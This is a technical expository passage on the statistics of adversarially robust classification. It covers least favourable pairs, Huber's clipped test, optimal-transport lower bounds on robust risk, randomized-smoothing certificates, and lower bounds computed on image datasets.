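Even for Gaussians, the sets that expand least differ from those chosen by the likelihood-ratio test if the classes have different spreads. Suppose both classes are one-dimensional Gaussians with mean 0, with standard deviation 1 for class +1 and 2 for class −1. Half-lines still expand least under each distribution, but they are poor tests because class −1 is more likely in both tails. The likelihood-ratio test assigns +1 to an interval around 0.

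Frank shows that the best robust region is also an interval, from −b to b. The endpoint satisfies the boundary condition that compares the two densities 2ε apart, which for equally common classes gives

b = [ε(A + B) + √(4ε²AB + 2(A − B)·ln(σ₋/σ₊))] / (A − B), where A = 1/σ₊² and B = 1/σ₋².

With σ₊ = 1 and σ₋ = 2, b is 1.36 without an adversary and 2.35 at ε = 0.5.

| Answers +1 when | Standard risk | Robust error on +1 | Robust error on −1 | Robust risk |
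|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.36 < x < 1.36 | 0.339 | 39.0% | 64.8% | 0.519 |
| −2.35 < x < 2.35 | 0.389 | 6.5% | 84.5% | 0.455 |
| always | 0.500 | 0% | 100% | 0.500 |

The adversary moves each boundary by almost 2ε, and the Bayes classifier again does worse than a constant rule. Standard and robust risk conflict here even with equal class proportions, unlike in the case of Gaussians of equal spread with ε < ‖μ‖.

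These intervals do not dominate every classifier. At ε = 2, a rule that answers −1 only when x < −2 has a robust error of 50.0% on class +1 and 97.7% on class −1. A centred interval with the same error on class +1 has an error of 98.1% on class −1. The rule is still useless, since a fair coin has an error of 50% on both classes, but the example shows that a general dominance theorem has to allow randomised tests.

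### Least favourable pairs

The general theorem replaces the class distributions P₊ and P₋ with a least favourable pair, P₊* and P₋*. A pair is least favourable if the adversary can turn P₊ into P₊* and P₋ into P₋*, and if no other permitted attack causes more errors on either class against any likelihood-ratio test between P₊* and P₋*. For two round Gaussians and a Euclidean adversary with ε < ‖μ‖, the shifted pair is least favourable.

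Whenever such a pair exists, the shifted-pair proof works for it too: for any classifier, some likelihood-ratio test between P₊* and P₋* dominates it.

Peter Huber introduced this approach in 1965 for data with a share of bad observations. In 1973 Huber and Volker Strassen showed that a least favourable pair exists whenever v(A), the largest probability that the adversary can give a region A, satisfies the earlier inequality, v(A ∪ C) + v(A ∩ C) ≤ v(A) + v(C), and some continuity requirements. For bounded moves, v(A) is the probability of A + B_ε, and Pydi and Jog proved that it meets these conditions in Euclidean space. A least favourable pair therefore exists for any two class distributions in Euclidean space and any radius, and likelihood-ratio tests between its members, with a coin toss at ties if necessary, dominate every classifier. The theorem does not specify the pair, which generally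 changes with the radius.

In the earlier four-point example, the pair is easy to find. The adversary moves class +1 inputs from 1 and 3 to 2, and from 4 to 3, and makes the mirror-image moves for class −1.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class +1 after the attack | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Class −1 after the attack | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |

The likelihood-ratio test with threshold 1 now labels 2 as −1 and 3 as +1, and its error is 0.20 on each class. This agrees with the single-threshold rule, which no likelihood-ratio test between the original distributions could match. The attacked distributions do not determine the labels of 1 and 4, where both probabilities are zero. Those labels still matter, because if 1 were labelled +1, the adversary could make every input of class −1 misclassified by moving it to 1 or to another input labelled +1. The general theorem must therefore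 also specify the labels where the likelihood ratio is undefined.

### Contaminated data and Huber's clipped test

Huber's adversary replaces a share κ of the observations with arbitrary values and leaves the rest unchanged, whereas a perturbing adversary may alter every observation by at most ε. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) compares three kinds of contamination, and the table adds bounded perturbations. The table assumes that S₋ is not empty.

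| What the adversary may do | Largest error on class +1 |
|---|---|
| Replace a share κ of observations | (1 − κ)·P₊(S₋) + κ |
| Change the probability of any event by up to κ | P₊(S₋) + κ, or 1 if smaller |
| Remove observations so that no probability grows by more than a factor 1 + κ | (1 + κ)·P₊(S₋), or 1 if smaller |
| Move every observation by up to ε | P₊(S₋ + B_ε) |

In the first three rows, the worst-case error depends on S₋ only through its ordinary probability, so regions with the same standard error are equally vulnerable, whatever their shape. For a decision about one observation, the ordinary Neyman-Pearson lemma therefore identifies the best regions, apart from the constant rules. The region's shape matters only in the last row, which is why the argument for the perturbing adversary needs isoperimetry or a shifted pair.

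Contamination becomes harder to handle when a test combines several observations. For the Gaussian classes with centres at 1 and −1, the usual test sums the log-likelihood ratios, which are −2x for an observation x. An observation from class +1 contributes −2 on average, so one false value at x = −50, which contributes 100, cancels about fifty good observations.

Huber's test limits the damage by clipping the likelihood ratio. Values above an upper limit c count as c, and values below a lower limit c′ count as c′. This is the ordinary likelihood-ratio test for the least favourable pair with densities

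p₊* = (1 − κ)·max(p₊, p₋/c) and p₋* = (1 − κ)·max(p₋, c′·p₊).

The adversary adds false class +1 observations where the evidence for class −1 would otherwise be strongest, and false class −1 observations where the evidence for class +1 would be. The limits c and c′ are chosen so that each density integrates to 1. For the two Gaussians with κ = 5%, c is about 6.65 and c′ is 1/c. Any observation beyond ±0.95 then counts as if it were at ±0.95, so one false value shifts the total by at most 1.9.

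*On Robust Hypothesis Testing with respect to the Hellinger Distance* (Modak, Balakrishnan and Suresh, 2025) gives an example where clipping is essential. The observations are uniform between 0 and 1. One hypothesis is uniform from −1 to 1, and the other is uniform from h to 1 + h, for a tiny h. The second nearly matches the true distribution, but a single observation below h makes its likelihood zero, so with enough observations the unclipped test almost certainly chooses the first.

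Modak and colleagues study tests that must find the closer of two hypotheses when neither is exactly true. Under squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the densities, no test can succeed in general unless the farther hypothesis is at least 3.41 times as far away as the closer one. The best known test requires a factor of 5.83. No one knows where the true limit lies between these figures.

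### How far do least favourable pairs extend?

A least favourable pair for one observation also works for any number of independent observations. Gül (2026), in *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing*, states this as an equivalence and adds that the same pair gives the best rate at which errors shrink as the sample grows. One can therefore search for the pair by solving the large-sample problem, which is often easier. Gül uses this method to extend Huber's pair for changes in probability to cases where the permitted change differs between the two hypotheses.

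The equivalence also covers bounded moves. Suppose sixteen observations come from the same class, centred at 1 or −1, and the adversary can move each by up to ε = 0.5. Without an adversary, the best test errs with probability Φ(−4), about 0.003%. The adversary can effectively halve each centre's distance from 0, which raises the error probability to Φ(−2), or 2.3%. Restoring the original error probability then takes 64 observations. If ε is at least 1, the adversary can make the two classes coincide, and no number of observations helps.

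Some adversaries have no least favourable pair in Huber's sense, such as one who may choose any distribution within a given Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure based on the average log-likelihood ratio) of the original. *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Likelihood Ratio Test* (Gül, 2026) states that a randomised test can be optimal for one observation in such cases, but its optimality usually does not extend to several. Gül derives tests that are optimal only in the large-sample limit.

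Even when the pair exists, performance can depend sharply on the adversary's strength. Vallinayagam and colleagues construct distributions on just three values for which a tiny relative increase in κ multiplies the necessary number of observations, n, by a power of n. For other three-valued distributions, a clipped test designed for slightly too little contamination fails in large samples, with its two error probabilities adding up to almost 1. However, changes in κ of order κ² alter the necessary sample size by at most a constant factor. These results concern contamination. For Gaussians with bounded moves, the necessary sample size is proportional to 1/(‖μ‖ − ε)² and changes smoothly until ε reaches ‖μ‖.

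### The transport formula

When the adversary's moves are bounded, we can calculate the lowest robust risk without first finding the best classifier. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, start from pairs of inputs, one from each class. If the two inputs are at most 2ε apart, the adversary can move both to the midpoint. The classifier then gives both the same answer, so it gets at most one right.

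The adversary therefore wants to pair off as much of the two classes as possible. Suppose they are equally common, and let D be the share of class +1 that remains unpaired under the best pairing. In the language of optimal transport, D is the least probability that has to travel more than 2ε when we turn one class into the other. Every pair costs the classifier at least one error, so its robust risk is at least ½(1 − D). Bhagoji and colleagues, and independently Pydi and Jog in a 2020 paper, proved that the best classifier attains this bound:

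lowest robust risk = ½(1 − D).

When ε = 0, only identical inputs can be paired, so D is the total variation distance between the classes and the formula gives the ordinary Bayes risk.

In the four-point example, the adversary can pair any two inputs at most two steps apart, which rules out only the pair (1, 4). Class +1 has probability 0.80 at input 4, and class −1 has 0.08 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.20 within reach of it, at inputs 2, 3 and 4. The remaining 0.60 must be paired with input 1, which is too far away, so D = 0.60 and the lowest robust risk is 0.20, as before.

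For the two Gaussians, Bhagoji and colleagues shift each class by ε towards the other and pair the inputs where the shifted densities overlap. The unpaired share, D, is 2Φ(‖μ‖ − ε) − 1, so the risk is Φ(−(‖μ‖ − ε)). With ‖μ‖ = 1 and ε = 0.5, D is 0.383 and the risk is 0.309, which agrees with the earlier result.

Pairing two distributions on a line by rank, with the lowest values matched to the lowest and so on, is the obvious method but can be a very bad choice here. Pydi (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning*, gives the example of two unit Gaussians with means 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1. Pairing by rank moves every input by 1, more than the permitted 0.2, so every input is left unpaired. The best pairing leaves out only 31% of inputs, which allows it to keep the rest within 0.2 of their partners.

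### Why the best classifier attains the bound

Pydi gives a short proof based on a theorem that Strassen published in 1965. Take any region A. Class −1 inputs in A can pair only with class +1 inputs within 2ε of A, so at least P₋(A) − P₊(A + B_2ε) of class −1 remains unpaired. Strassen's theorem says that the region with the largest such shortage determines D exactly:

D = the largest possible value of P₋(A) − P₊(A + B_2ε).

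To connect this with classifiers, let the core of S₋ be the inputs more than ε from S₊. These are the inputs where the classifier answers −1 whatever the adversary does. For equally common classes, the robust risk is

½(1 − [P₋(core) − P₊(S₋ + B_ε)]).

Everything within ε of the core lies in S₋, so everything within 2ε of it lies in S₋ + B_ε. The bracket is therefore at most the shortage for A = core, which is at most D. Conversely, for any region A, a classifier can assign −1 to A + B_ε and +1 elsewhere. Its core contains A, and its −1 region expands to A + B_2ε, so the bracket is at least the shortage for A. If A has the worst shortage, this classifier is therefore optimal.

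This also gives a way to prove that a proposed classifier is optimal. Any pairing gives a lower bound on the risk of every classifier, so if a classifier's risk equals that bound, both the classifier and the pairing are optimal. Pydi reports that guessing the classifier is usually easy but finding the pairing is hard. For two Gaussians with equal means and different spreads, the pairing treats five parts of the line separately. In the example above with standard deviations 1 and 2 and ε = 0.5, it leaves about 9% of each class unpaired.

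When one class is more common than the other, part of it must remain unpaired. The lowest robust risk is then the largest share of all inputs that the adversary can turn into errors by pairing, counting one error per pair. In the Gaussian example where class +1 makes up 20% of inputs, this risk is 0.186. The adversary can pair all but 0.014 of the rare class's 0.200, and that 0.014 is the small advantage over a constant rule found earlier.

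The formula also shows when no classifier can beat guessing. If the classes are equally common and D = 0, the best robust risk is one half. On a line, D = 0 exactly when each percentile of one class lies within 2ε of the same percentile of the other. Gaussians with equal spread meet this condition once ε reaches μ. If the spreads differ, percentiles far out in the tails are arbitrarily far apart, so at every radius some classifier beats guessing, even if only slightly.

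Simpler measures of distance lose most of this information. If W is the smallest average distance that probability mass must be moved to turn one class's distribution into the other's, the robust risk is at least ½(1 − W/(2ε)). For the two round Gaussians, W is 2‖μ‖, so this bound is zero or negative for every ε up to ‖μ‖, which is the whole range where a classifier can do better than guessing.

### Does a best classifier always exist, and is there only one?

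Pydi and Jog prove that, in Euclidean space, some classifier attains the lowest robust risk and some attack attains the highest risk that an adversary can force. Neither side can improve by changing its choice alone, so the risk is the same whichever side commits first. They extend this equality to more general spaces where any two points have a midpoint, because the adversary must be able to move paired inputs to the same point. In those spaces, however, their theorem doesn't guarantee that a best classifier exists.

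Two classifiers that differ only on a set of probability zero can have different robust risks, so uniqueness needs a new definition. Frank treats two optimal classifiers as equivalent if every region between their intersection and their union is also optimal. When the classes have densities and ε > 0, all optimal classifiers are equivalent if and only if, under some optimal attack, the two weighted densities are equal only on a set of probability zero. This resembles the converse of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, where only ties allow optimal tests to differ, but here the ties are between the attacked distributions.

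Several classifiers can tie for the lowest robust risk even when the original problem has no ties. In one of Frank's examples, inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and class +1 has probability ¼ below 0 and ¾ above it. The Bayes classifier has a single threshold at 0. But for ε up to ⅓, every threshold between −ε and ε has the same, lowest possible robust risk, ¼ + ¾ε. At ε = 0.2, the standard risk of these classifiers ranges from 0.25 for the threshold at 0 to 0.30 for the thresholds at ±0.2, so choosing a threshold other than 0 reduces accuracy without reducing robust risk.

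The same waste can occur among classifiers that count as equivalent. Suppose class −1 has density 0.2 between −¼ and ¼, and class +1 has density 0.6 in the rest of the interval from −1 to 1. At ε = ⅛, always answering +1 is optimal, with a robust risk of 0.10. Answering −1 between −⅛ and ⅛ leaves the robust risk unchanged, because the adversary can still spoil every class −1 input, but it halves the standard risk from 0.10 to 0.05. (Frank gives a difference four times as large, more than the total probability of class −1.)

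Sometimes the best classifier is unique at every radius but one. If the class-weighted densities are (1 + x)/6 and (1 − x)/3 between −1 and 1, the best classifier has a single threshold until ε reaches √1.5 − 1 ≈ 0.22. At that radius it ties with the rule that always predicts the more common class, and at larger radii that rule is the unique optimum.

On a line, Frank proves that the number of intervals in each optimal decision region cannot increase with the adversary's strength ε, provided that the inputs fill a single interval and both classes are possible throughout it. In higher dimensions, an optimal −1 region can always be replaced by an equivalent one made entirely of balls of radius ε, and so can an optimal +1 region. This rules out thin spikes and isolated points but allows many shapes besides a half-space. How to tell when the optimal region is unique remains an open question.

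## How does this differ from using the lemma to certify a single prediction?

In machine learning, the Neyman-Pearson lemma is best known for its role in randomized smoothing, a way to guarantee that no small perturbation of a particular input can change a classifier's answer. Randomized smoothing works with any data because the defender adds the Gaussian noise, whereas the dominance result for two Gaussian classes depends on the distribution of the data itself.

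### Voting over noisy copies

The method starts with a base classifier f, which can be any classifier, including a neural network of any size. To classify an input x, it makes many copies of x, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction to each copy, and returns the class that f outputs most often. This procedure is called the smoothed classifier, and the guarantee applies to it, not to f.

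If the perturbation δ is short compared with σ, the distributions of noisy copies around x and x + δ overlap heavily, so the vote can change only a little, even if the decision regions of f are very irregular.

### From the lemma to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much the vote can change. Let A be the class with the most votes at x, B the runner-up, and p_A and p_B their shares of the vote.

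Take the noise around x, N(x, σ²I), as the null hypothesis and the noise around x + δ as the alternative, and count any answer other than A as a rejection. The base classifier is then a test with level 1 − p_A, and its power is the share of the vote that A fails to win at x + δ. By the lemma, the most powerful test at this level rejects on a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. The Gaussian shift inequality, with distances in units of σ, gives

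share of A at x + δ ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),
share of any other class at x + δ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ).

Class A stays ahead as long as the first bound exceeds the second, which means

‖δ‖ < R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

For example, if σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, then R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16.

| Length of δ | Smallest possible share of A | Largest possible share of B |
|---|---|---|
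| 0 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 90.8% | 9.2% |
| 1 | 62.8% | 37.2% |
| 1.16 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1.5 | 25.0% | 75.0% |

In certification, the most powerful test is the base classifier that loses the most votes when the adversary adds δ. The half-space that was the best classifier in the dominance argument is therefore the worst one consistent with the observed vote.

When certifying a single prediction, x is fixed, so the lemma can handle each δ separately and the proof does not need isoperimetry. Every direction of δ has its own worst base classifier, but the bound depends only on the length of δ. Under robust risk, the adversary can choose a different δ for every input, so calculating the risk involves expanded regions.

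### Estimating the vote

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class, then 100,000 fresh copies to find a lower bound on p_A that has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. They use one minus this bound as p_B. Even if all 100,000 copies are assigned to the guessed class, the lower bound stays below 1, so the radius never exceeds about 3.81σ.

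Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of images, and on 49% it was right with a certified radius of at least 0.5. With σ = 1, it was right on only 44%, but it had a certified radius of at least 3 on 12%.

Replacing p_B with 1 − p_A certifies nothing when p_A is below one half, even if the runner-up is far behind. Separate estimates of p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.1 would give a radius of 0.51σ. But bounding 1,000 classes separately would leave each bound only a thousandth of the permitted failure probability, which makes the bounds loose. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) reduces this looseness by pooling the unlikely classes, which typically leaves three to five groups.

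### The two uses side by side

| | Dominance for two Gaussian classes | Certificate for one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Distributions under test | The two classes, P₊ and P₋ | The noise around x and around x + δ |
| Half-space given by the lemma | The best decision region at its level | The worst base classifier for the observed vote |
| Assumption about the data | Each class is Gaussian | None |
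| Guarantee | Some threshold rule is at least as good as a given classifier on both classes | The smoothed classifier's answer is the same everywhere within R of x |

A certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a classifier that is confidently wrong at x will remain wrong within the certified radius.

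Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Apart from sampling error, one minus this share is an upper bound on that classifier's robust risk, whereas the dominance result gives a lower bound on the robust risk of every classifier for the data it covers.

For two round Gaussian classes, the two bounds can be equal. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing a two-class linear classifier doesn't change its predictions, and that R, calculated from the exact vote, is then the distance from x to the boundary. If the base classifier is the best robust threshold rule, its certified accuracy is therefore one minus the lowest possible robust risk. In the earlier example with ‖μ‖ = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, this is 81.4%, and no smoothed classifier can do better.

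With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the certified radius R is 0.23. By Ford and colleagues' calculation, at least half of an image's noisy copies have an error within that same distance. These results are compatible because the errors are the base classifier's, while the certificate covers the smoothed classifier, whose answer depends on the base classifier's votes across all noisy copies.

### In what sense is the radius tight?

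Cohen and colleagues prove that R is the largest radius one can certify from p_A and p_B alone. For every perturbation δ longer than R, some base classifier gives A and B exactly these shares of the vote at x but gives A fewer votes than B at x + δ.

For a particular base classifier, however, R can be far smaller than the true robust radius. Cohen and colleagues give an example on a line with σ = 1, where the base classifier outputs −1 on an interval centred at 0 and +1 everywhere else. If the interval runs from −0.668 to 0.668, the vote for +1 at x = 0 is 50.4%, and the certified radius is only 0.01. Yet no perturbation changes the smoothed classifier's answer, because the noisy input is most likely to land in the interval when x is at its centre. Moving x in either direction therefore raises the vote for +1, which reaches 55.5% at x = 0.5. R is small because it must also hold for a base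 classifier that outputs +1 on a half-line and has the same vote at 0, and the boundary of that half-line is only 0.01 away.

Measuring the vote at a second noise level would rule out that half-line. At σ = 2, the base classifier in the example outputs +1 on 73.8% of the noisy copies of x = 0, compared with only 50.2% for the half-line. Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, combine such measurements with a generalised Neyman-Pearson lemma, which compares one density with a weighted sum of several others. They use the extra noise only to gather information about the base classifier, so it does not reduce the smoothed classifier's accuracy.

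Using enough noise distributions provably brings the bound as close as desired to the true worst case, although the proof needs a number of distributions that grows exponentially with the dimension. The standard bound, which uses only one distribution, can be too low. In a test with noise drawn uniformly from a ball, the vote for the correct class rose when the ball grew slightly for nearly half of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, which cannot happen where the standard bound is exact.

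### Lipschitz bounds

A function is L-Lipschitz if its output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. The shift inequality implies that Φ⁻¹ of each class's vote share is Lipschitz with L = 1/σ, and R follows from this. Brau and colleagues use the same idea to explain networks whose layers have known Lipschitz constants. If a network's scores are L-Lipschitz in Euclidean distance, the certified radius is the gap between the top two scores divided by √2·L. Calculating it takes one run of the network, with no sampling error.

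The radius from smoothing can also be larger if the base classifier is known to be Lipschitz. The worst-case half-space switches abruptly from A to another class at its boundary. If the base classifier outputs a probability for A that is L-Lipschitz, the worst case is instead a ramp of width 1/L, so A loses votes more slowly as the input moves. Delattre and colleagues give a formula for the improvement. With L = 4 and σ = 0.12, the standard bound allows Φ⁻¹ of the vote share to change by up to 8.3 per unit of distance. Their formula lowers this to 7.0 where A has half the vote, so the radius is about 18% larger for a very narrow majority.

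A certificate based on a Lipschitz constant is a guarantee only if the constant is a proven upper bound. For one 110-layer network trained with noise, the constant near the test inputs is estimated at 19, but multiplying the layers' constants gives a provable bound of 9.7 billion. The gains in certified accuracy are therefore presented as approximations.

Lipschitz proofs also work better when the noise level depends on the input. If x and x + δ receive different values of σ, their noise distributions differ in spread as well as position. In 3,072 dimensions, a 5% difference in σ lets a likelihood-ratio test distinguish them with both error rates below 3%, so the worst-case bound from the lemma is almost useless. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) avoids this problem with two smoothed models. The first sets σ and has a certified radius within which σ stays the same. The second classifies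 the input using that σ and has its own certified radius. The final certified radius is the smaller of the two.

### Text and images together

For text, the noise replaces tokens (words or parts of words) at random. The likelihood ratio then takes only certain values, and ties have positive probability, as in Tabri's example with three inputs. Finding the worst base classifier becomes a fractional knapsack problem, which is solved by filling a container of limited capacity with the items that have the most value per unit of weight and splitting the last item to fit. The items are the possible noisy texts, and the capacity is the level, 1 − p_A. Each text's weight is its probability under the noise around the original text, and its value is its probability under the noise around the altered text.

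*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu et al., 2026) extends this to inputs that combine text with an image. The likelihood ratio is the text ratio multiplied by the image ratio. Gaussian noise on the image makes this product continuous, which removes the ties, so finding the worst case for a given text change only requires solving one equation for the threshold. Separate certificates for the text and the image do not protect against an adversary who changes both, because the worst-case region depends on the product of the two ratios.

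The method was tested on a safety filter, using memes that the filter flagged as unsafe only when given the text and image together. The average certified image radius was 3.76 when the adversary could also add one token to the text, compared with 3.99 when the text was fixed. These radii are large partly because the smoothed filter flags an input if more than 0.0046% of the vote is "unsafe". Under this rule, an evenly split vote certifies a radius of 3.9σ, whereas a majority rule would certify nothing.

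### Certificates from privacy theory

The trade-off curves that Dong and colleagues use to measure privacy lead to the same certificate. Let T be the trade-off curve for the noise around x and around x + δ. After the perturbation, class A's share of the vote is at least T(1 − p_A), and every other class's share is at most 1 − T(p_B). Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) show in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* that comparing these two bounds gives R again when the noise is Gaussian.

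The benefit of this version is that privacy theory has rules for combining several noisy steps. If a classifier examines an input several times with noise levels σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the radius is the same as for a single look with noise level σ, where

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …

This remains true if each step depends on the results of earlier ones. For example, two noisy observations with a standard deviation of about 0.71 each give the same radius as one with a standard deviation of 0.5.

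Lyu and colleagues use this rule against ℓ∞ perturbations, where ordinary smoothing is weak. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image can change at once, a Euclidean radius of 1.16 covers changes of only 1.16/√3072 ≈ 0.021 to each, or about 5 steps on a scale of 255. They use the first look to pick out the relevant parts of the image, so the second can use less noise because the adversary has fewer values to exploit. On ImageNet this raised certified accuracy by up to 1.6 percentage points.

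*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) covers adversaries who change the training data as well as the test input. It describes each random step by a set of straight lines that together determine its trade-off curve, a form that lets a computer combine steps with different kinds of randomness. One such step divides the training data into N parts, trains a model on each, and picks a model at random for every vote. Changing k training examples affects at most k of the models, so the trade-off curve T becomes

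(1 − k/N)·T(α/(1 − k/N)).

With N = 100, k = 5, σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, a test perturbation of length 0.5 leaves class A with at least 85.9% of the vote. Without the changes to the training data, this lower bound is 90.8%.

### Cheaper guarantees

Sampling still takes a lot of computation. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, ran the network 2,000 times per image for the standard certificate. Their alternative uses 50 runs to choose the answer and one to decide whether to approve it, with a rule that they calibrate on a sample of unperturbed inputs. At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, it approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for the standard certificate.

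In this test, the rule that needs less computation allows at most a 5% probability of approving an answer that the adversary has changed. That probability is an average over inputs from the same distribution as the calibration sample, so the guarantee depends on the data and does not hold for each prediction separately.

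## What does the result say about trained classifiers?

The dominance lemma applies to any classifier, including a trained neural network, so for two round Gaussian classes some threshold rule on x·μ is at least as good as the network. If training involves random choices, the lemma applies to every network that training could produce.

If class +1 is Gaussian with spread 1, a network's ordinary test error on that class also limits how robust it can be. For example, if the network errs on 5% of unperturbed inputs from the class, the isoperimetric inequality implies that its robust error there at ε = 0.5 is at least Φ(−1.645 + 0.5) ≈ 12.6%. This calculation doesn't require knowing the centre of either class.

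Finding the better threshold rule requires knowing the direction of μ, which a developer has to estimate. If the classes are equally common, the obvious estimate is the average of y·x over the training examples. With n examples in d dimensions, its error is about √(d/n) in length and almost entirely perpendicular to μ. For ‖μ‖ = 1, ε = 0.5 and d = 3,072 (the size of a CIFAR-10 image), a rule with threshold 0 and estimated weights has a robust risk of about 41.8% with 3,072 training examples and 31.9% with 50,000. The best possible is 30.9%.

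### Learning a linear rule without assuming Gaussian data

Dobriban and colleagues also give a guarantee for linear classifiers that holds for any data distribution. For each linear rule, compare its robust risk with its robust error rate on n training examples. With probability at least

1 − exp(C(d − δ²n)),

where C is a constant, the two differ by at most δ for all linear rules at once. The guarantee becomes useful when δ is somewhat larger than √(d/n). The linear rule with the lowest robust training error then has a robust risk within 2δ of the best linear rule's. If the classes are Gaussian with equal covariance, the best linear rule is also the best classifier of any kind.

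The adversary does not worsen this rate because expanding a half-space gives another half-space. The robust errors of a linear rule on each class therefore form a half-space, and half-spaces are a simple enough family that the fraction of samples in each one converges to its probability uniformly over the family.

For 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, √(d/n) is about 0.25, far more than the excess of 0.01 in the Gaussian example. The guarantee is looser because it must hold for every distribution and every linear rule.

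Minimising the number of robust training errors is also computationally hard, so people usually minimise a convex loss instead. For equally common Gaussian classes, Dobriban and colleagues prove that minimising a strictly decreasing convex loss gives the best robust weights. They state the same result for unequal classes, with a threshold of 0, but their proof averages over the two classes as if they were equally common. Logistic regression without an adversary is a counterexample, since for Gaussian classes it recovers the Bayes threshold, x·μ = q/2.

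### Why is it harder to learn over all classifiers?

An unrestricted classifier can memorise its training data. Suppose no two training inputs from different classes lie within 2ε of each other. The classifier can then assign each training input's label to every point within ε of that input, which makes its robust training error zero even if its labels elsewhere are useless.

In high dimensions, a classifier can have zero robust error on the training set even when the classes overlap heavily. In the example with ‖μ‖ = 1 and d = 3,072, two inputs from different classes are typically about 78 apart, while an adversary with ε = 0.5 can make two inputs coincide only if they are at most 1 apart. So the lowest robust error on the training set is zero, but no classifier can get below 30.9% on new inputs.

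Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, study how the lowest robust risk on a sample relates to the lowest robust risk on the whole distribution. They prove a central limit theorem for the sample value around its own average, but that average can be far from the true value, as in the memorisation example. Their second theorem is centred on the true value, but it requires smoothing the data first. The obstacle is that, outside low dimensions, the family of functions that describe optimal classifiers is usually too large for the standard statistical tools.

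A strict distance limit also makes the lowest risk sensitive to tiny changes in the data. Kim and Kwon give an example with three classes of one point each, where the limit barely allows the adversary to move all three points to the same place. If the classes are equally common, every classifier then errs at least two thirds of the time. If one point starts slightly further away, the adversary can no longer make it coincide with either of the others, and the lowest risk falls to one third.

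### Lower bounds computed on image datasets

In 2019, Bhagoji and colleagues used the transport formula to compute the lowest possible robust error on three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. They compared these bounds with the errors of the best robustly trained networks of the time. The gap widened as the permitted perturbation grew and was especially large on CIFAR-10.

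The bound was proposed as a yardstick for defences, but a large gap between a classifier's robust risk and the bound does not prove that better training could close it. The bound is calculated as if the images in the dataset were the entire distribution, so a classifier that memorises them can attain it. For a dataset drawn from the Gaussian classes above, the same calculation would give a bound of zero, and a network with a robust risk of 30.9% would seem to have much room for improvement even though it was already optimal.

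With more than two classes, the adversary may be able to move inputs from several classes to the same point. For a possibly randomised classifier, let ψ(x) be the lowest probability it gives to the correct class of x at any point where the adversary can move x. If the adversary can move several inputs, each from a different class, to the same point, their ψ values sum to at most 1. The lowest robust error is one minus the largest average of ψ that satisfies these constraints.

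The number of constraints grows very quickly with the number of classes. García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, keep the calculation manageable by considering only small groups of classes, and test the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Omitting constraints can only lower the calculated error, so the result is still a valid lower bound, but it may be too low. For example, if three equally common inputs from different classes can all reach one point, the true minimum error is 2/3, but considering only pairs gives 1/2.

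Networks usually train on cross-entropy, the average of −ln v, where v is the probability the network gives to the right class. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the bounds to this loss. The constraints stay the same, but the quantity to maximise becomes the average of ln ψ. Since −ln v is never less than 1 − v, the older bound was already valid for cross-entropy, though often too low. In the example with three inputs, the older bound is 0.67 and the new one is ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

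### Gaussian classes inside a network

Even if images are not Gaussian, a network might convert them into features that are. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* tries this with FARE-4, an image encoder that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. The method keeps the encoder fixed and adds layers that produce 128 features. Its loss encourages the features of each class to form a separate, roughly round Gaussian cloud. The method then fits a Gaussian to each class and applies the ordinary Bayes classifier to the features.

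A formula gives how far the features can safely move. For two classes with equal spreads that are the same in every direction, this is exactly the distance to the flat boundary between them. Dividing it by the encoder's Lipschitz constant near the image gives a safe radius for the image.

Each column of the table compares the reported certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the highest accuracy among the four earlier methods in the same comparison.

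| Euclidean radius | 0 (clean) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian features | 90.1% | 84.5% | 78.2% | 40.5% |
| Best earlier method | 86.2% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 39.5% |

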